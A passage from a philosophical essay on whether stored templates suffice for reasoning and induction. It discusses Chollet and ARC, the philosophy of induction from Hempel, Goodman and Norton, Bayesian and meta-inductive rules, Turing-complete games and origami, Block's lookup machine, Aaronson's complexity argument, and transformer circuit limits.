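Chollet distinguishes a program that performs a task from the system that produced the program. He argues that if an engineer writes a chatbot by listing an answer to each possible question, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. The same goes for ELIZA, whose users had to write any new templates themselves.

In a 2023 remark that Willison quotes on his weblog, Chollet likened a language model to a database of millions of programs and a prompt to a search query. This database is continuous, unlike an ordinary one, so a query can land between stored programs and retrieve a blend of them. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports another comparison, in which skill is travelling on existing roads and intelligence is building roads to new places.

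Suppose a puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair the largest shape takes on the colour of the smallest. A system might have stored one program that turns the largest shape red and another that copies a colour from the corner of the grid. If it relied on retrieval, it would return one of these programs or something in between. A system that used synthesis would combine the separate parts "find the largest shape", "find the smallest shape" and "copy a colour" into a new program and check it against the examples.

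Chollet's opinion of language models has shifted. In 2024, according to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, he thought they could not reason generally and that making them larger would not help. According to a note later added to that post, results from OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, should make readers take general reasoning in language models more seriously. The Decoder reports that Chollet came to regard 2024 as a turning point because systems had begun to adapt to a problem while working on it.

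His position in 2026 is more qualified. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, still says that basic language models can only memorise patterns and interpolate between them. It says that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, the ability to handle problems for which they have no ready method, but work well only where the underlying model already has knowledge of the subject and answers can be checked exactly during training. According to the paper, reasoning models are still tied to what they practised, but they now practise chains of reasoning for particular tasks.

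This comes close to the reply that models learn more general templates. A stored chain of reasoning covers far more problems than a stored answer. The paper describes how developers could build such a store: a model generates new puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. It suggests that something like this happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned the colour code. That is good evidence that the model had encountered ARC material before, but it does not show how much this contributed to its success.

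### Stating a rule and following it

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, attributes the failures of language models to their design. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11 when asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, and gave the difference as 0.21. When asked how to compare decimals, it correctly explained the method and worked through the same pair as an example. GPT-4o also chose 9.11, citing the numbering of software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9.

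Zhang makes three claims about why a model can have a good template for explaining a rule but a bad one for applying it. First, the numbers that represent a token average over its uses in many contexts, so "9.11" is never represented purely as a decimal. Second, the feed-forward layers, which must produce the result of a calculation, can only approximate exact operations. Third, training to predict the next token rewards a good explanation and a good answer separately, and nothing in it makes the answer follow from the explanation.

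The evidence for this is narrower than the conclusion. Zhang studied models without tools or structured reasoning aids, mainly from the LLaMA 2, Claude and GPT-4 families. He relied partly on two-dimensional plots of the models' internal numbers to infer that explanation and execution follow separate pathways, and he acknowledges that these plots may miss relevant structure. He also cites a proof that intermediate steps let a transformer solve problems it could not solve in one pass, but he regards such steps as a way around the flaw. Defenders of the sufficiency claim need not accept that description, because they always meant templates applied repeatedly with a record of the results.

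People also sometimes fail to follow rules they can state. In Lupyan's earlier experiments, some educated adults mistook 798 for an odd number. Such failures are therefore a poor test of whether a system reasons as people do.

### Whether model-building is itself a template

Ruthenis and Chollet both contrast fitting stored material to a problem with building something new for it. But in Chollet's formal definition, the system that writes new programs is itself a program on a universal Turing machine, so a rewriting system could carry out every step of writing them. Chollet also counts inborn strategies for turning experience into skill as part of intelligence, and does not subtract them as knowledge. By that standard, a stock of very abstract templates for constructing models would be intelligence, or a large part of it.

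An interview with Chollet in Fast Company Middle East likewise describes fluid intelligence as combining patterns "on the fly to form a new model". Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a small working example, AlexNot, a program without neural networks built for the ARC puzzles. AlexNot varies candidate programs and selects those that compress the data well, while stored pattern-matchers guide the search. A version for scientific data rediscovered known differential equations from sparse and noisy measurements by building equations from simpler parts and testing them against the data.

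Building a model therefore need not involve anything that templates lack. It differs from retrieval in how the steps fit together. A model-builder keeps a candidate, compares its predictions with the problem, and changes the part that failed, while a retriever returns the best match and fills in its slots. Ruthenis still has a serious claim about how language models work and what they cost to run, but it doesn't identify an operation that people can perform and templates cannot.

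Recent models appear to build some representations of new problems, rather than only matching stored templates. In ARC-AGI-3, players must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts and named one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model correctly identifies what an action does but misunderstands the game as a whole. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which scored far higher, expressed the rules of each game in logical form and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. In one game, it recorded the direction of a hub, the lengths of the mechanisms and which control performed each operation.

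The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he accepts that Astra builds them but says the key unknown is how robust the ability is. Changing a single rule partway through a game could test this. A system that builds models should revise one line of its notes and keep predicting everything else correctly. A system that had matched the whole game to a stored type would have to find another type, and its errors should spread to parts of the game that had not changed.

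A reader of Ruthenis's later post proposed a bigger test. Developers would remove everything about general relativity from a model's training data, give the trained model one textbook on the subject, and ask it to solve research problems at the level of a competent graduate student. The reader expected a language model to fail because the hard part is finding the right conceptual setup. Success would show that a model can go well beyond subject-specific templates, but not whether it used more abstract ones, since people who believe in abstract templates would also expect it to succeed.

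Telling those two possibilities apart requires looking for limits. If a system builds models from a fixed stock of abstract patterns, it should fail on some problems that are as easy to describe as ones it solves. Chollet cites an example in humans. People are very good at finding the shortest route that visits every one of a small number of points on a map. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than someone who goes to the farthest remaining point each time, even though the task has changed by only one word. Ruthenis takes this kind of unevenness in machines as a sign of templates.

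## The view that induction has no general template

An inference can be good or bad regardless of the process that produced it. Logicians can often recognise a good deduction by its form alone, without knowing anything about its subject. One template for valid deductions is "If p, then q; q is false; so p is false", where p and q can be any statements. For example, if it rained overnight, the street is wet; the street is not wet; so it did not rain overnight.

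Many philosophers have hoped that good inductions share a form. The oldest candidate is enumerative induction: some As are B, so all As are B. With a complete set of such templates, a system could judge any induction without knowing anything about its subject. Some philosophers think no such set exists.

### Inventing the sea of air

The philosopher Carl Hempel argued in *Scientific Inquiry*, a chapter of his 1966 textbook *Philosophy of Natural Science*, that there is no general mechanical rule for coming up with theories from data.

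One of his examples is the suction pump. People in Galileo's time knew that it could raise water only about 34 feet. Galileo's pupil Torricelli proposed that the Earth lies under a sea of air, whose weight pushes the water up the pump. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should hold up a column of mercury only about 34/14 feet high. Torricelli tried it, and the column stood at about 30 inches, as predicted. Pascal reasoned that the column should be shorter on a mountain, where there is less air overhead. His brother-in-law found that it was over three inches shorter at the top of the Puy-de-Dôme than at the bottom.

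A description of the pumps would mention water, pistons and heights, but not a sea of air. Hempel did not believe that a mechanical rule could turn such a description into a theory built on a concept the description lacks. Theories about electrons similarly rest on observations, such as the spectra of gases, that people can describe without mentioning electrons.

He accepted that rules can produce hypotheses in simple cases. If someone measures a copper rod's length at several temperatures, a standard method will fit a curve that gives its length at other temperatures. But the curve involves no new concept, and whoever fits it has already assumed that the rod's length depends on temperature alone. The same method fails for the volume of a gas in a cylinder with a movable piston, because the volume also depends on pressure.

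Hempel concluded that scientists invent hypotheses and then test them, and that rules of induction can at most be used to assess how well the evidence supports an existing hypothesis. He thought mathematics was similar, since checking a proof is mechanical but finding an important theorem is not.

Hempel's argument gives good reason to doubt that any rule leads straight from data to the right theory, but no good reason to think that a computer can't invent and test theories. Mechanical rules can introduce symbols that aren't in their input, as Markov's templates do when they turn the numeral 101 into strokes. A program could write out theories containing new terms, one after another, and test each against the data. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, extends this approach to every computable hypothesis.

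Hempel also cites the chemist Kekulé, who said he discovered the ring structure of benzene while dozing by the fire, when a snake in the flames seemed to seize its own tail. Hempel takes this as a sign that discovery is very different from systematic inference. But Kekulé's story could equally describe someone matching a familiar shape to a new problem.

### Green and grue

In the 1940s, Hempel had the more modest aim of defining by form alone when evidence confirms a hypothesis. Nelson Goodman argued in *The New Riddle of Induction* (1955) that this could not work either. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is evidence that other pieces do, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to think the other men there are, although the inference has the same form.

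Goodman then invented a word that made the problem much worse. Suppose that something is "grue" if somebody examines it before 2031 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2031 and it is blue. (Goodman left the date open.) A grue emerald does not have to change colour. If every emerald that people have examined so far is green, then every one of them is also grue, which allows two inferences:

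- All emeralds examined so far are green, so all emeralds are green.
- All emeralds examined so far are grue, so all emeralds are grue.

The inferences have the same form and rest on the same observations, but the first implies that an emerald not dug up until 2031 will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue. Only the first is acceptable. With other invented words, one could use the same emeralds to support any prediction, even one about roses.

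Goodman argued that we cannot rule out "grue" by banning words whose definitions mention a date, because whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean the same as "grue" with the colours swapped. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need to mention a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2031, and otherwise bleen". Banning any hypothesis that has an equivalent mentioning a particular place or time would exclude every hypothesis. "All grass is green", for example, is equivalent to "All grass in London or elsewhere is green".

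Goodman concluded that the grammatical form of a hypothesis does not determine whether its instances confirm it. In his next lecture, he proposed that "green" is the better word because people have used it in so many predictions. A system would have to learn about this usage from the history of the language, because the inference itself does not contain that information.

### Bismuth and wax

John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, reached a broader conclusion from two more ordinary inferences:

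- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do.

Chemists routinely make inferences like the first from a few samples and publish the results in textbooks. The second inference is unreliable because "wax" refers to various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

Norton defines a formal theory of induction as one that has a universal template and accepts any inference made by filling its slots. A defender of enumerative induction might require the As to be uniform, to rule out generalizing about the melting point of wax. But pieces of bismuth also differ, in shape and location. The defender could specify the kind of uniformity that matters for melting points, but then the rule would no longer be universal. If the kind is left unspecified, "uniform" just means "suitable for enumerative induction", which is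 circular. Norton thinks that no proposed template can both apply everywhere and work properly.

In Norton's own material theory, facts about the subject warrant an induction. Samples of a chemical element are generally alike in their physical properties, which warrants the inference about bismuth. There is no corresponding fact about wax. The fact about elements has exceptions, such as sulphur, which has several forms with different melting points, so the conclusion about bismuth is very likely rather than certain. Such facts hold only in particular fields, which is why Norton's slogan is "All induction is local".

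Mendel's work provides another example. Expecting other peas to show his three-to-one ratio was a good induction, but when he crossed hawkweeds, the hybrids mostly bred true. Biologists later found that hawkweeds usually produce seeds without fertilisation. The induction from peas works only for plants that reproduce as peas do, and we can't identify this limit from the induction's form.

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2021) argues that each field has its own logic of induction. One of his examples, which he also discusses in *Author's responses* (2020), is Marie Curie's work on radium chloride. From a tiny sample, she inferred that all radium chloride forms crystals like those of barium chloride. She did not infer that all radium chloride is in Paris or that she had prepared all of it, though both were true of her sample. She could tell which property would generalize because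 more than a century of research had shown that each substance generally has one characteristic crystal form.

Norton argues that other supposedly universal principles also depend on facts about the subject. One is that scientists should choose the simplest curve that fits their data. For a growing population, they would choose an exponential curve, even though it has infinitely many terms when written as a polynomial. They consider it simple because they know how growth works. Another is to infer the best explanation. If a trial found that prayer healed patients, a theist might accept divine intervention, while an atheist would suspect a flaw in the trial. Both could accept the principle and still disagree because of their other beliefs.

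If Norton is right, people get better at induction mainly by learning more facts. For example, astronomers used Newton's theory of gravity to infer from irregularities in the motion of Uranus that Neptune existed. Norton finds it hard to say which standard template this inference follows, but anyone who accepts Newton's theory can see that the inference is strong.

Alan Baker has suggested following general templates by default until there is a reason not to. Norton replies that a default should usually be right, whereas enumerative induction would fail for almost any A and B. It looks reliable because people illustrate it with well-chosen examples, such as green emeralds.

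### Facts that need inductions of their own

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies induction. One cannot answer that it will work because it has worked before, since that is itself an induction. Norton thinks this problem arises only if there are universal rules to justify. But people learned by induction that samples of an element are alike, and that induction needed another fact to warrant it, and so on.

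In *A Material Solution to the Problem of Induction*, Norton (2009) considers this regress harmless. Samples of an element have the same melting point because they consist of the same kind of atom in the same arrangement, and scientists learned this from experiments in chemistry and physics. Following the chain of facts backwards therefore leads through ordinary scientific findings. A formal theory, by contrast, needs a second rule to justify the first and a third to justify the second, and nobody provides these further rules.

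The philosopher Thomas Kelly asked how the first induction could have been warranted, since whoever made it had only observations and what followed from them deductively, which do not seem enough to warrant anything further. Norton doubts that there was a first induction. Early humans probably formed beliefs from hunches, hearsay and faulty memories long before anyone distinguished these from inferences. He compares this to chickens and eggs, which evolved gradually from ancestors that were neither.

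Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn object that the warranting facts must become more and more general until the argument goes in a circle. Norton answers that scientific facts support one another in a tangle rather than a neat hierarchy. He has since called his 2003 treatment of Hume's problem "too hasty", although he still thinks its basic idea was sound.

These replies work better for a mature science than for a beginner. A chemist who doubts that elements are uniform can look up the evidence, but a learner who knows almost nothing has no such evidence. A gradual start also does not explain why hunches tended to improve.

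### Probability as the general template

Bayesians have a different candidate for a general template. They represent beliefs as probabilities and update them by Bayes' theorem. If H is a hypothesis and E is new evidence, the theorem gives the probability of H after learning E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Suppose someone gives the hypothesis that all swans are white a probability of 0.5 and then sees a white swan. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the swan would be white was 1. To update the probability, they also need the chance that the swan would be white if the hypothesis is false. If that second chance is 0.9, the probability of the hypothesis rises only to about 0.53, but if it is 0.1, the probability rises to about 0.91. Norton points out that Bayes' theorem does not supply that second chance, which depends on what one believes about swans. In his view, each choice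 of numbers creates a small inductive logic for one subject.

Goodman's emeralds show this gap even more clearly. Every emerald examined before 2031 will be green whether all emeralds are green or all are grue, so the evidence multiplies the probabilities of both hypotheses by the same factor. Someone who thought "green" a thousand times as likely as "grue" before seeing any emeralds should still think so after seeing a million, because Bayes' theorem only preserves the preference they started with.

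A Bayesian can reply that a template is supposed to have slots, and that facts about swans and emeralds belong in them. Norton answers that the template does not fit every subject. He imagines a lottery that draws one number from all the positive whole numbers, favouring none. The probabilities should be equal and add up to 1, but equal probabilities would add up to infinity if each were above zero, and to zero if each were zero. Bayesians can avoid this problem by dropping the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate outcomes must add up to the probability of the whole, but they would then be adjusting the template to suit the case.

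The philosopher of physics John Earman complains that Norton undervalues Bayesian methods. Norton concedes that they are immensely useful and says he rejects only the claim that they apply everywhere. The two sides are therefore fairly close on templates. They agree that good inductions need information about the subject, but disagree about whether one general form can always express it.

### Choosing methods by their record

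Schurz has proposed a rule, which he calls meta-induction, for choosing among methods of prediction, and he thinks it is justified in every possible world. The rule gives more weight to the available methods that have been more successful so far. Sterkenburg traces the mathematics to a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice.

Suppose ten forecasters give the chance of rain each day, and their errors are scored from 0 to 1. For common measures of error and a suitable choice of weights, the meta-inductivist's average error after n days is at most √(ln 10 ÷ 2n) higher than the best forecaster's. After 10,000 days, that is about 0.011. This limit is a mathematical result, so it holds however the weather behaves, but it does not guarantee good forecasts, because all ten forecasters could be poor.

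The second step of the argument uses this result to defend ordinary induction about events. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, argues that ordinary induction has a better record than its rivals, so a meta-inductivist should rely on it. This step is more controversial than the first. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, questions whether the justification carries over from methods to events, and Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, raises two further problems.

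Schurz and Thorn, in *The material theory of object-induction and the universal optimality of meta-induction*, argue that the two theories complement each other, with Norton's local rules applying to events and Schurz's universal rule to methods. If so, there is a universal template, but it only chooses among methods already supplied. It also gives no reason to prefer a forecaster who expects green emeralds to one who expects grue ones, because their records will be identical until 2031.

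### A stock of local templates

Norton's theory is about what makes inductions good, and he says he is not trying to reconstruct how scientists arrive at them, so the theory does not directly contradict the sufficiency claim. It rules out a single template that gives good inductions whatever fills its slots, but it seems compatible with many local templates. This is an inference from his theory, not a claim he makes about how people think.

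Norton's replies to critics support the inference. He notes that a statement such as "samples of elements are generally uniform in their properties" is a fact that also authorises inferences. One could write it as a template: if a sample of X has property P, then all samples of X have P. X must be an element, so bismuth fits but wax does not, and P must be a physical property. Learning such a fact would amount to adding a template to the stock.

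Norton's argument also does not affect the proof that a rewriting system can compute anything computable. A universal rewriting system is general in a different sense, because it can carry out any induction, including one about grue emeralds. The quality of its conclusions depends on the templates and facts it contains.

Getting the right concepts requires more than collecting observations. A template for elements is useless to someone who cannot tell which substances are elements, and chemists mostly could not before Lavoisier's work in the eighteenth century. *Reviving Material Theories of Induction* (McCaskey, 2020) describes an older tradition, going back to Aristotle, that treats induction without formal rules. In that tradition, the hard part is forming good concepts, and generalising is easy afterwards. Norton grants that concepts matter and that Curie made her inference after others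 had done the hard work of finding the right ones, but he argues that modern science needs more than good concepts.

A defender of templates could say that more abstract templates propose new concepts and that experiments rule out the bad ones. This would avoid Hempel's objection, because a proposal can be mechanical without being reliable. But no experiment before 2031 can rule out "grue", so whatever proposes the concepts must already favour "green". No such preference can be right in every possible world, as the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning also suggest. The defender still has to explain where a learner's preferences come from and why they suit the actual world so well.

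## The objection that universality is too easily had

Another objection to the sufficiency claim is that although templates with repetition and memory can compute anything computable, this doesn't matter. So many other systems have the same power that universality cannot distinguish a system that reasons from one that doesn't.

Folded paper, for example, can perform universal computation. Hull and Zakharevich (2023) proved in *Flat origami is Turing Complete* that creases in a flat sheet can simulate Rule 110, a procedure that works on a row of 0s and 1s. At each step, every 0 with a 1 on its right becomes a 1, every 1 between two other 1s becomes a 0, and every other digit stays the same. Matthew Cook had proved in 2004 that Rule 110 is capable of universal computation. In the origami version, some creases are optional, and whether each of these folds depends on the input and on other creases.

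Universality is common. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (Dalaklis and Fields, 2026) added a trading card game to a list of universal systems that already included Magic: The Gathering and the computer game Civilization. The *'computability' directory* on gwern.net also has entries for PowerPoint, the type systems of Java and Rust, and the automation rules in Jira, an office tool for tracking tasks. Even a simple linear predictor is universal if it reads back its own output. Universality is not automatic, though, since one entry in the directory, about a pair of commands for finding files and making folders, is marked as retracted.

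These results idealise the systems, as the theorem about templates does. Pitt (2021), in *Turing Tumble is Turing-Complete*, had to assume that a marble toy had an infinitely long board and unlimited pieces.

Any of these systems could replace templates in the sufficiency argument. If human inductions are computable, then each has a crease pattern that computes it, given enough paper. Nobody would take this as a theory of how Mendel reasoned. The theorem about templates does refute the claim that some computable inferences are beyond them, but it gives no more reason to explain Mendel's inference by templates than by creases.

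### Goats in Age of Empires II

In *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, Adrian de Wynter (2026) built a small neural network out of goats in the strategy game's map editor. A goat on grass represents 0 and a goat on a bridge represents 1. The network's basic component is a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Enough NAND gates can compute any function of a fixed number of bits.

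The network has two inputs and two adjustable weights. One gate checks whether the first input equals the first weight, another does the same for the second pair, and a third outputs 1 only if both pairs match. With both weights set to 1, the network outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes logical AND. Another circuit compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the weights. De Wynter writes on his project page, *A Perceptron in Age of Empires II*, that he had tested this training circuit in a hardware design language but was still scripting it in the game.

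He also proves that an idealised version of the game is Turing-complete. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats*, the proof uses buildings as memory cells and active farms to represent the current state.

De Wynter says he is arguing neither for nor against human-like attributes in language models, so his argument is not that they are no more intelligent than a strategy game. He argues that any sufficiently powerful medium could run a language model and produce the same responses, but that people would interpret them differently depending on the medium. For example, the people of Greater Boston could carry out a model's calculations by texting one another, and few observers would conclude that Boston felt fear. When people attribute fear to a chatbot, they may be responding partly to its smooth prose and familiar chat window.

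De Wynter also criticises experiments that assume the attribute they are meant to detect. A positive result then rests on circular reasoning, and a negative result doesn't show whether the assumption or the experiment was at fault. According to The Decoder, he found that 57% of the 315 papers he examined assumed human-like traits in their premises. He proposes measuring what a system does under stated conditions without treating the result as evidence of understanding or emotion.

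His example is less troubling for claims about induction than for claims about feelings. If the people of Boston carried out a computation that led from Mendel's counts to his hereditary factors, they would arrive at Mendel's theory. The theory would be right, and plant breeders could use it, even if one disputed whether Boston understood it.

A universal system can run any program, whereas a reasoner would be one particular program running on it. The same maze full of goats could run a program that infers Mendel's factors or one that prints random letters. The theorem is therefore not evidence that a given template system reasons, nor is the absurdity of computing with goats evidence that it doesn't.

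### Block's conversation machine

A system could also imitate intelligence without being universal. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have written out every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed time, such as an hour. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line from it.

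Block argued against the behaviourist idea that intelligence is just the ability to respond sensibly. His machine can do that, but he thought it no more intelligent than a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its responses. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) says that people who think language models only match surface statistics are in effect treating them as approximations of Block's machine.

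Nobody could build the machine, because the table would be too large. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and every input is 1,000 tokens long, a table with an entry for each possible input needs 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. Leaving out nonsense, as Block did, doesn't help enough. With only ten sensible choices for each token, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs, while one estimate from cosmology puts the limit for any observable process at about 10¹²² bits.

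### Aaronson on why size matters

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson cites that estimate in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), where he uses a similar table for a different argument. People decide that someone they are talking to is conscious after exchanging a finite amount of information, for which he generously allows 10²⁰ bits. A table of every possible conversation up to that length, with what a particular person would say next, would be finite, so a computer with enough memory could follow it. Computability theory therefore does not rule out a computer that passes as a person in conversation, and anyone who claims that no computer could do so has to argue from the resources required.

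The same reasoning makes the sufficiency claim almost empty. People have made only a finite number of inductions, each from finite evidence. A table could list them all, with Mendel's counts in one column and his theory in the next. If the claim requires only that suitable templates exist, then templates without slots, applied once, satisfy it, and Turing-completeness is irrelevant.

Penrose, who thinks that mathematical insight goes beyond computation, accepted that a computer might happen to contain the right answers, but thought the odds against it absurdly large. Aaronson replies that Penrose has then given up looking for a task that people can do and computers can't, and argues instead from what is inside the computer. He suggests that Penrose would do better to claim that any program able to pass as human needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. There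 is no compelling evidence for this claim, and Aaronson sees little hope of proving it with current mathematics.

He considers the difference between polynomial and exponential growth especially useful for philosophy. Whether a task takes n steps or 2n depends too much on the details of the machine, and asking only whether the number of steps is finite ignores differences such as that between finding a solution and checking one.

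Some philosophers and computer scientists had already used this difference to answer John Searle. In Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a program holds a conversation although nothing in the room understands it. His critics said that the story encourages people to imagine something like a giant table. They argued that a program small enough to exist would have to represent concepts, learn and reason, because nothing else would explain how it could be so small.

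Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but doesn't endorse it. It implies that of two programs with identical behaviour, one could be conscious and the other not, only because of how fast the resources they need grow. Compactness may also be weaker evidence of concepts than the critics suppose, since a pocket calculator replaces an enormous multiplication table with a short procedure, and few people would say it has concepts.

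Templates with slots can avoid the exponential growth. A table for sorting strings of 1,000 As and Bs needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰¹. A single template that replaces BA with AB sorts any such string in at most 250,000 steps. The worst case is 500 Bs followed by 500 As, where every B has to pass every A.

The sorting example generalizes, because any Turing machine can be encoded in templates, with each instruction becoming a few templates and each step becoming one replacement. So if a compact and fast Turing machine can make an inference, a compact and fast template system can too. Aaronson's argument therefore applies to Block's table and to any store that needs a new template for almost every new case, as Ruthenis suspects language models do, but not to template systems in general. If Searle's critics are right, a small set of templates that made many inductions like Mendel's would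 have to contain concepts.

Such a set might still be impossible to find in practice. The mathematician Gil Kalai pointed out to Aaronson that an efficient program for passing as human might exist even if finding it took exponential resources.

### The heuristics hypothesis

In 2024, one writer proposed that everything neural networks do is a composition of heuristics. A heuristic here is a simple local function that the network learned from its training data, such as a small look-up or a yes-or-no test. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. For example, to decode a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet, a network might use one heuristic to turn B into A, another to turn C into B, and other parts to chain these steps together.

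The proposal's author admitted that one can describe almost anything this way if there is no limit on the number of heuristics. Without such a limit, the hypothesis is compatible with any prediction about what future systems will do.

In the discussion that followed, one reader pointed out that GPT-4 decoded ciphers with short shifts better than ciphers with long ones, and took this as a sign that it was using a general method to work through the shifts. The author replied that letter-shifting heuristics would give the same result if the network could combine them only to a limited extent. Since the hypothesis set no limit in advance, it could fit this evidence either way.

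The author hoped to make the hypothesis testable by adding that people would be able to understand the heuristics. Another reader objected that this was a separate claim. Anyone can understand a logic gate, but a computer made of gates is practically impossible to understand at that level. The reader suggested several possible restrictions:

- each heuristic depends on fewer than five heuristics below it and influences fewer than five above it;
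- its inputs and outputs carry at most 30 bits;
- one can understand it without referring to more than four others in the same layer;
- the model uses it in fewer than five different ways;
- the model has fewer than 50 layers of heuristics.

The exact numbers are arbitrary, but researchers could find a network that breaks these limits. The author agreed that restrictions would make the hypothesis stronger, but wanted more experiments before choosing any. A reader of a later post, *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, raised the similar objection that enough shallow circuits can produce almost any behaviour.

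*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) instead predicts which tasks models will fail. It holds that a model succeeds only if its training data contained similar enough tasks. Compared with difficulty, rarity should therefore predict success better for models than for people. The essay's example is "chmess", a version of chess with slightly different rules. A typical person might play chess only somewhat better than chmess, but a typical model should play chess far better than chmess.

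This claim could turn out to be false, which is an advantage over the unrestricted heuristics hypothesis. But the theory allows models to do rare tasks that they can break down into common ones. For example, few people have asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but both parts are familiar. Every computation breaks down into familiar steps if divided finely enough, so this exception could explain away any success. To prevent that, someone would have to specify before the test how similar a task must be to common ones and how far a model may divide it.

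### "Just" pattern matching

*Mathematics as information compression via the matching and unification of patterns* (2018) uses "matching" about as broadly as possible. One can write any simple logic gate as a table, match the inputs to a row, and read off the output. The paper does this for the NAND gate. Since NAND gates are in principle enough to build the core of any general-purpose computer, the paper takes this as evidence that its form of pattern matching is fundamental to all computation. In this sense, both de Wynter's goats and a program that proves theorems match patterns.

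If every computation is pattern matching, saying that a language model just matches patterns is no criticism. Critics who say this usually mean that the model has learned by rote and will fail on unfamiliar problems. That follows only if matching means something narrower, such as retrieving a stored case and making small changes to it. Critics would be clearer if they dropped the phrase and stated a prediction that researchers could test, for example that the model cannot infer an abstract rule or carry out a plan.

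Defenders of the claim that templates are enough can make the same mistake. Turing-completeness supports their claim only if "template" is used broadly enough to cover the instructions of any computer. It does not support the narrower claim that people or models reason by adapting stored cases.

In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro describes a pattern in such dismissals. Someone who has already decided that a system can't be intelligent sees it do something that would count as intelligent in another system, and calls it imitation. One of his examples is a 2017 experiment in which bumblebees learned to roll a ball to a target for sugar by watching another bee. When tested alone, they rolled the closest ball instead of the one they had seen moved, so they were not simply copying. Gilestro says sceptics have still attributed findings like this to reflexes.

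Gilestro asks sceptics to say at what point they would accept that a system was no longer mimicking. Their answer should describe a test that someone could run, apply the same standard to people and animals, and stay the same after the results come in. He does not object to more specific doubts, such as whether a benchmark is valid, as long as evidence could change the doubter's mind.

Objections to how a system works are not always evasive, though. Block's machine would pass any conversational test within its time limit, but discovering the table inside it would still be a good reason to doubt its intelligence. Gilestro accepts that a single objection about mechanism can be valid, and he treats evidence about a system's inner workings as relevant alongside its behaviour.

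De Wynter puts more of the burden of proof on those who credit machines with intelligence. He adapts Morgan's canon, a nineteenth-century rule for studying animals, to say that nobody should explain a machine's behaviour by higher mental processes if a simpler explanation works. Template matching is a simpler explanation only if it doesn't need too many templates, because an explanation with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ templates is not simple even if each template is.

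Gilestro's question also applies to people who think templates are enough. They should be able to describe an induction they would accept as beyond templates. If their only answer is an induction no computer could make, then no list of actual inductions could count against their view, because a table could reproduce the whole list.

### Limits on a store of templates

A limit on the number of templates would exclude Block's table, but it is not enough by itself. Rule 110 needs only eight templates, one for each combination of a digit and its two neighbours, because the programmer can put a whole program in the starting row. The limit should therefore cover everything the system contains before it receives the evidence, including stored text and any program in its starting string.

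The size of each template matters too. A single template could contain all of Mendel's counts as its fixed part and output his theory. If templates can have only a few symbols and slots, the system has to build the theory in steps, and researchers can check whether those steps would work on other evidence.

The claim also needs a restriction on where the templates come from. If defenders can add a template for each discovery after someone has made it, their store will always be sufficient. They should finalize the store before the test and build it from material that doesn't contain the answer. A system could still form new templates while it works, as Soar does, but the rules for forming them would have to be in the original store.

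With these restrictions, the claim about Mendel would be that a store of short templates leads from his counts to his factors in a feasible number of steps. The store would have to be small enough to fit in a brain and drawn from what someone could have learned before he began his experiments in 1856. The same store should also produce other theories from the evidence their discoverers had, to rule out one chosen to suit Mendel. If each further theory required so many more templates that the store grew about as long as a list of the theories, it would be little better than Block's table.

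## Whether language models are Turing-complete

The theorem about templates applies to language models only if the models have the repetition and memory that it requires. Researchers have proved both that they do and that they don't. Both results can be right because the proofs rest on different assumptions about how often the model runs, how much of its own text it can reread, and which parts of it may grow with the size of the problem.

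### What one pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass takes the same number of steps however long the input is. Each layer processes every position at once. Computer scientists therefore compare a transformer to a circuit of logic gates, in which signals flow from the inputs to the output without looping back. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path through it.

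The class of problems called TC⁰ consists of those that circuits with these properties can solve:

- the depth stays the same however long the input is;
- the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length;
- each gate computes NOT, AND, OR or majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1;
- every gate except NOT can have any number of inputs.

A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so each problem needs a family of circuits, and a simple program must be able to generate them all.

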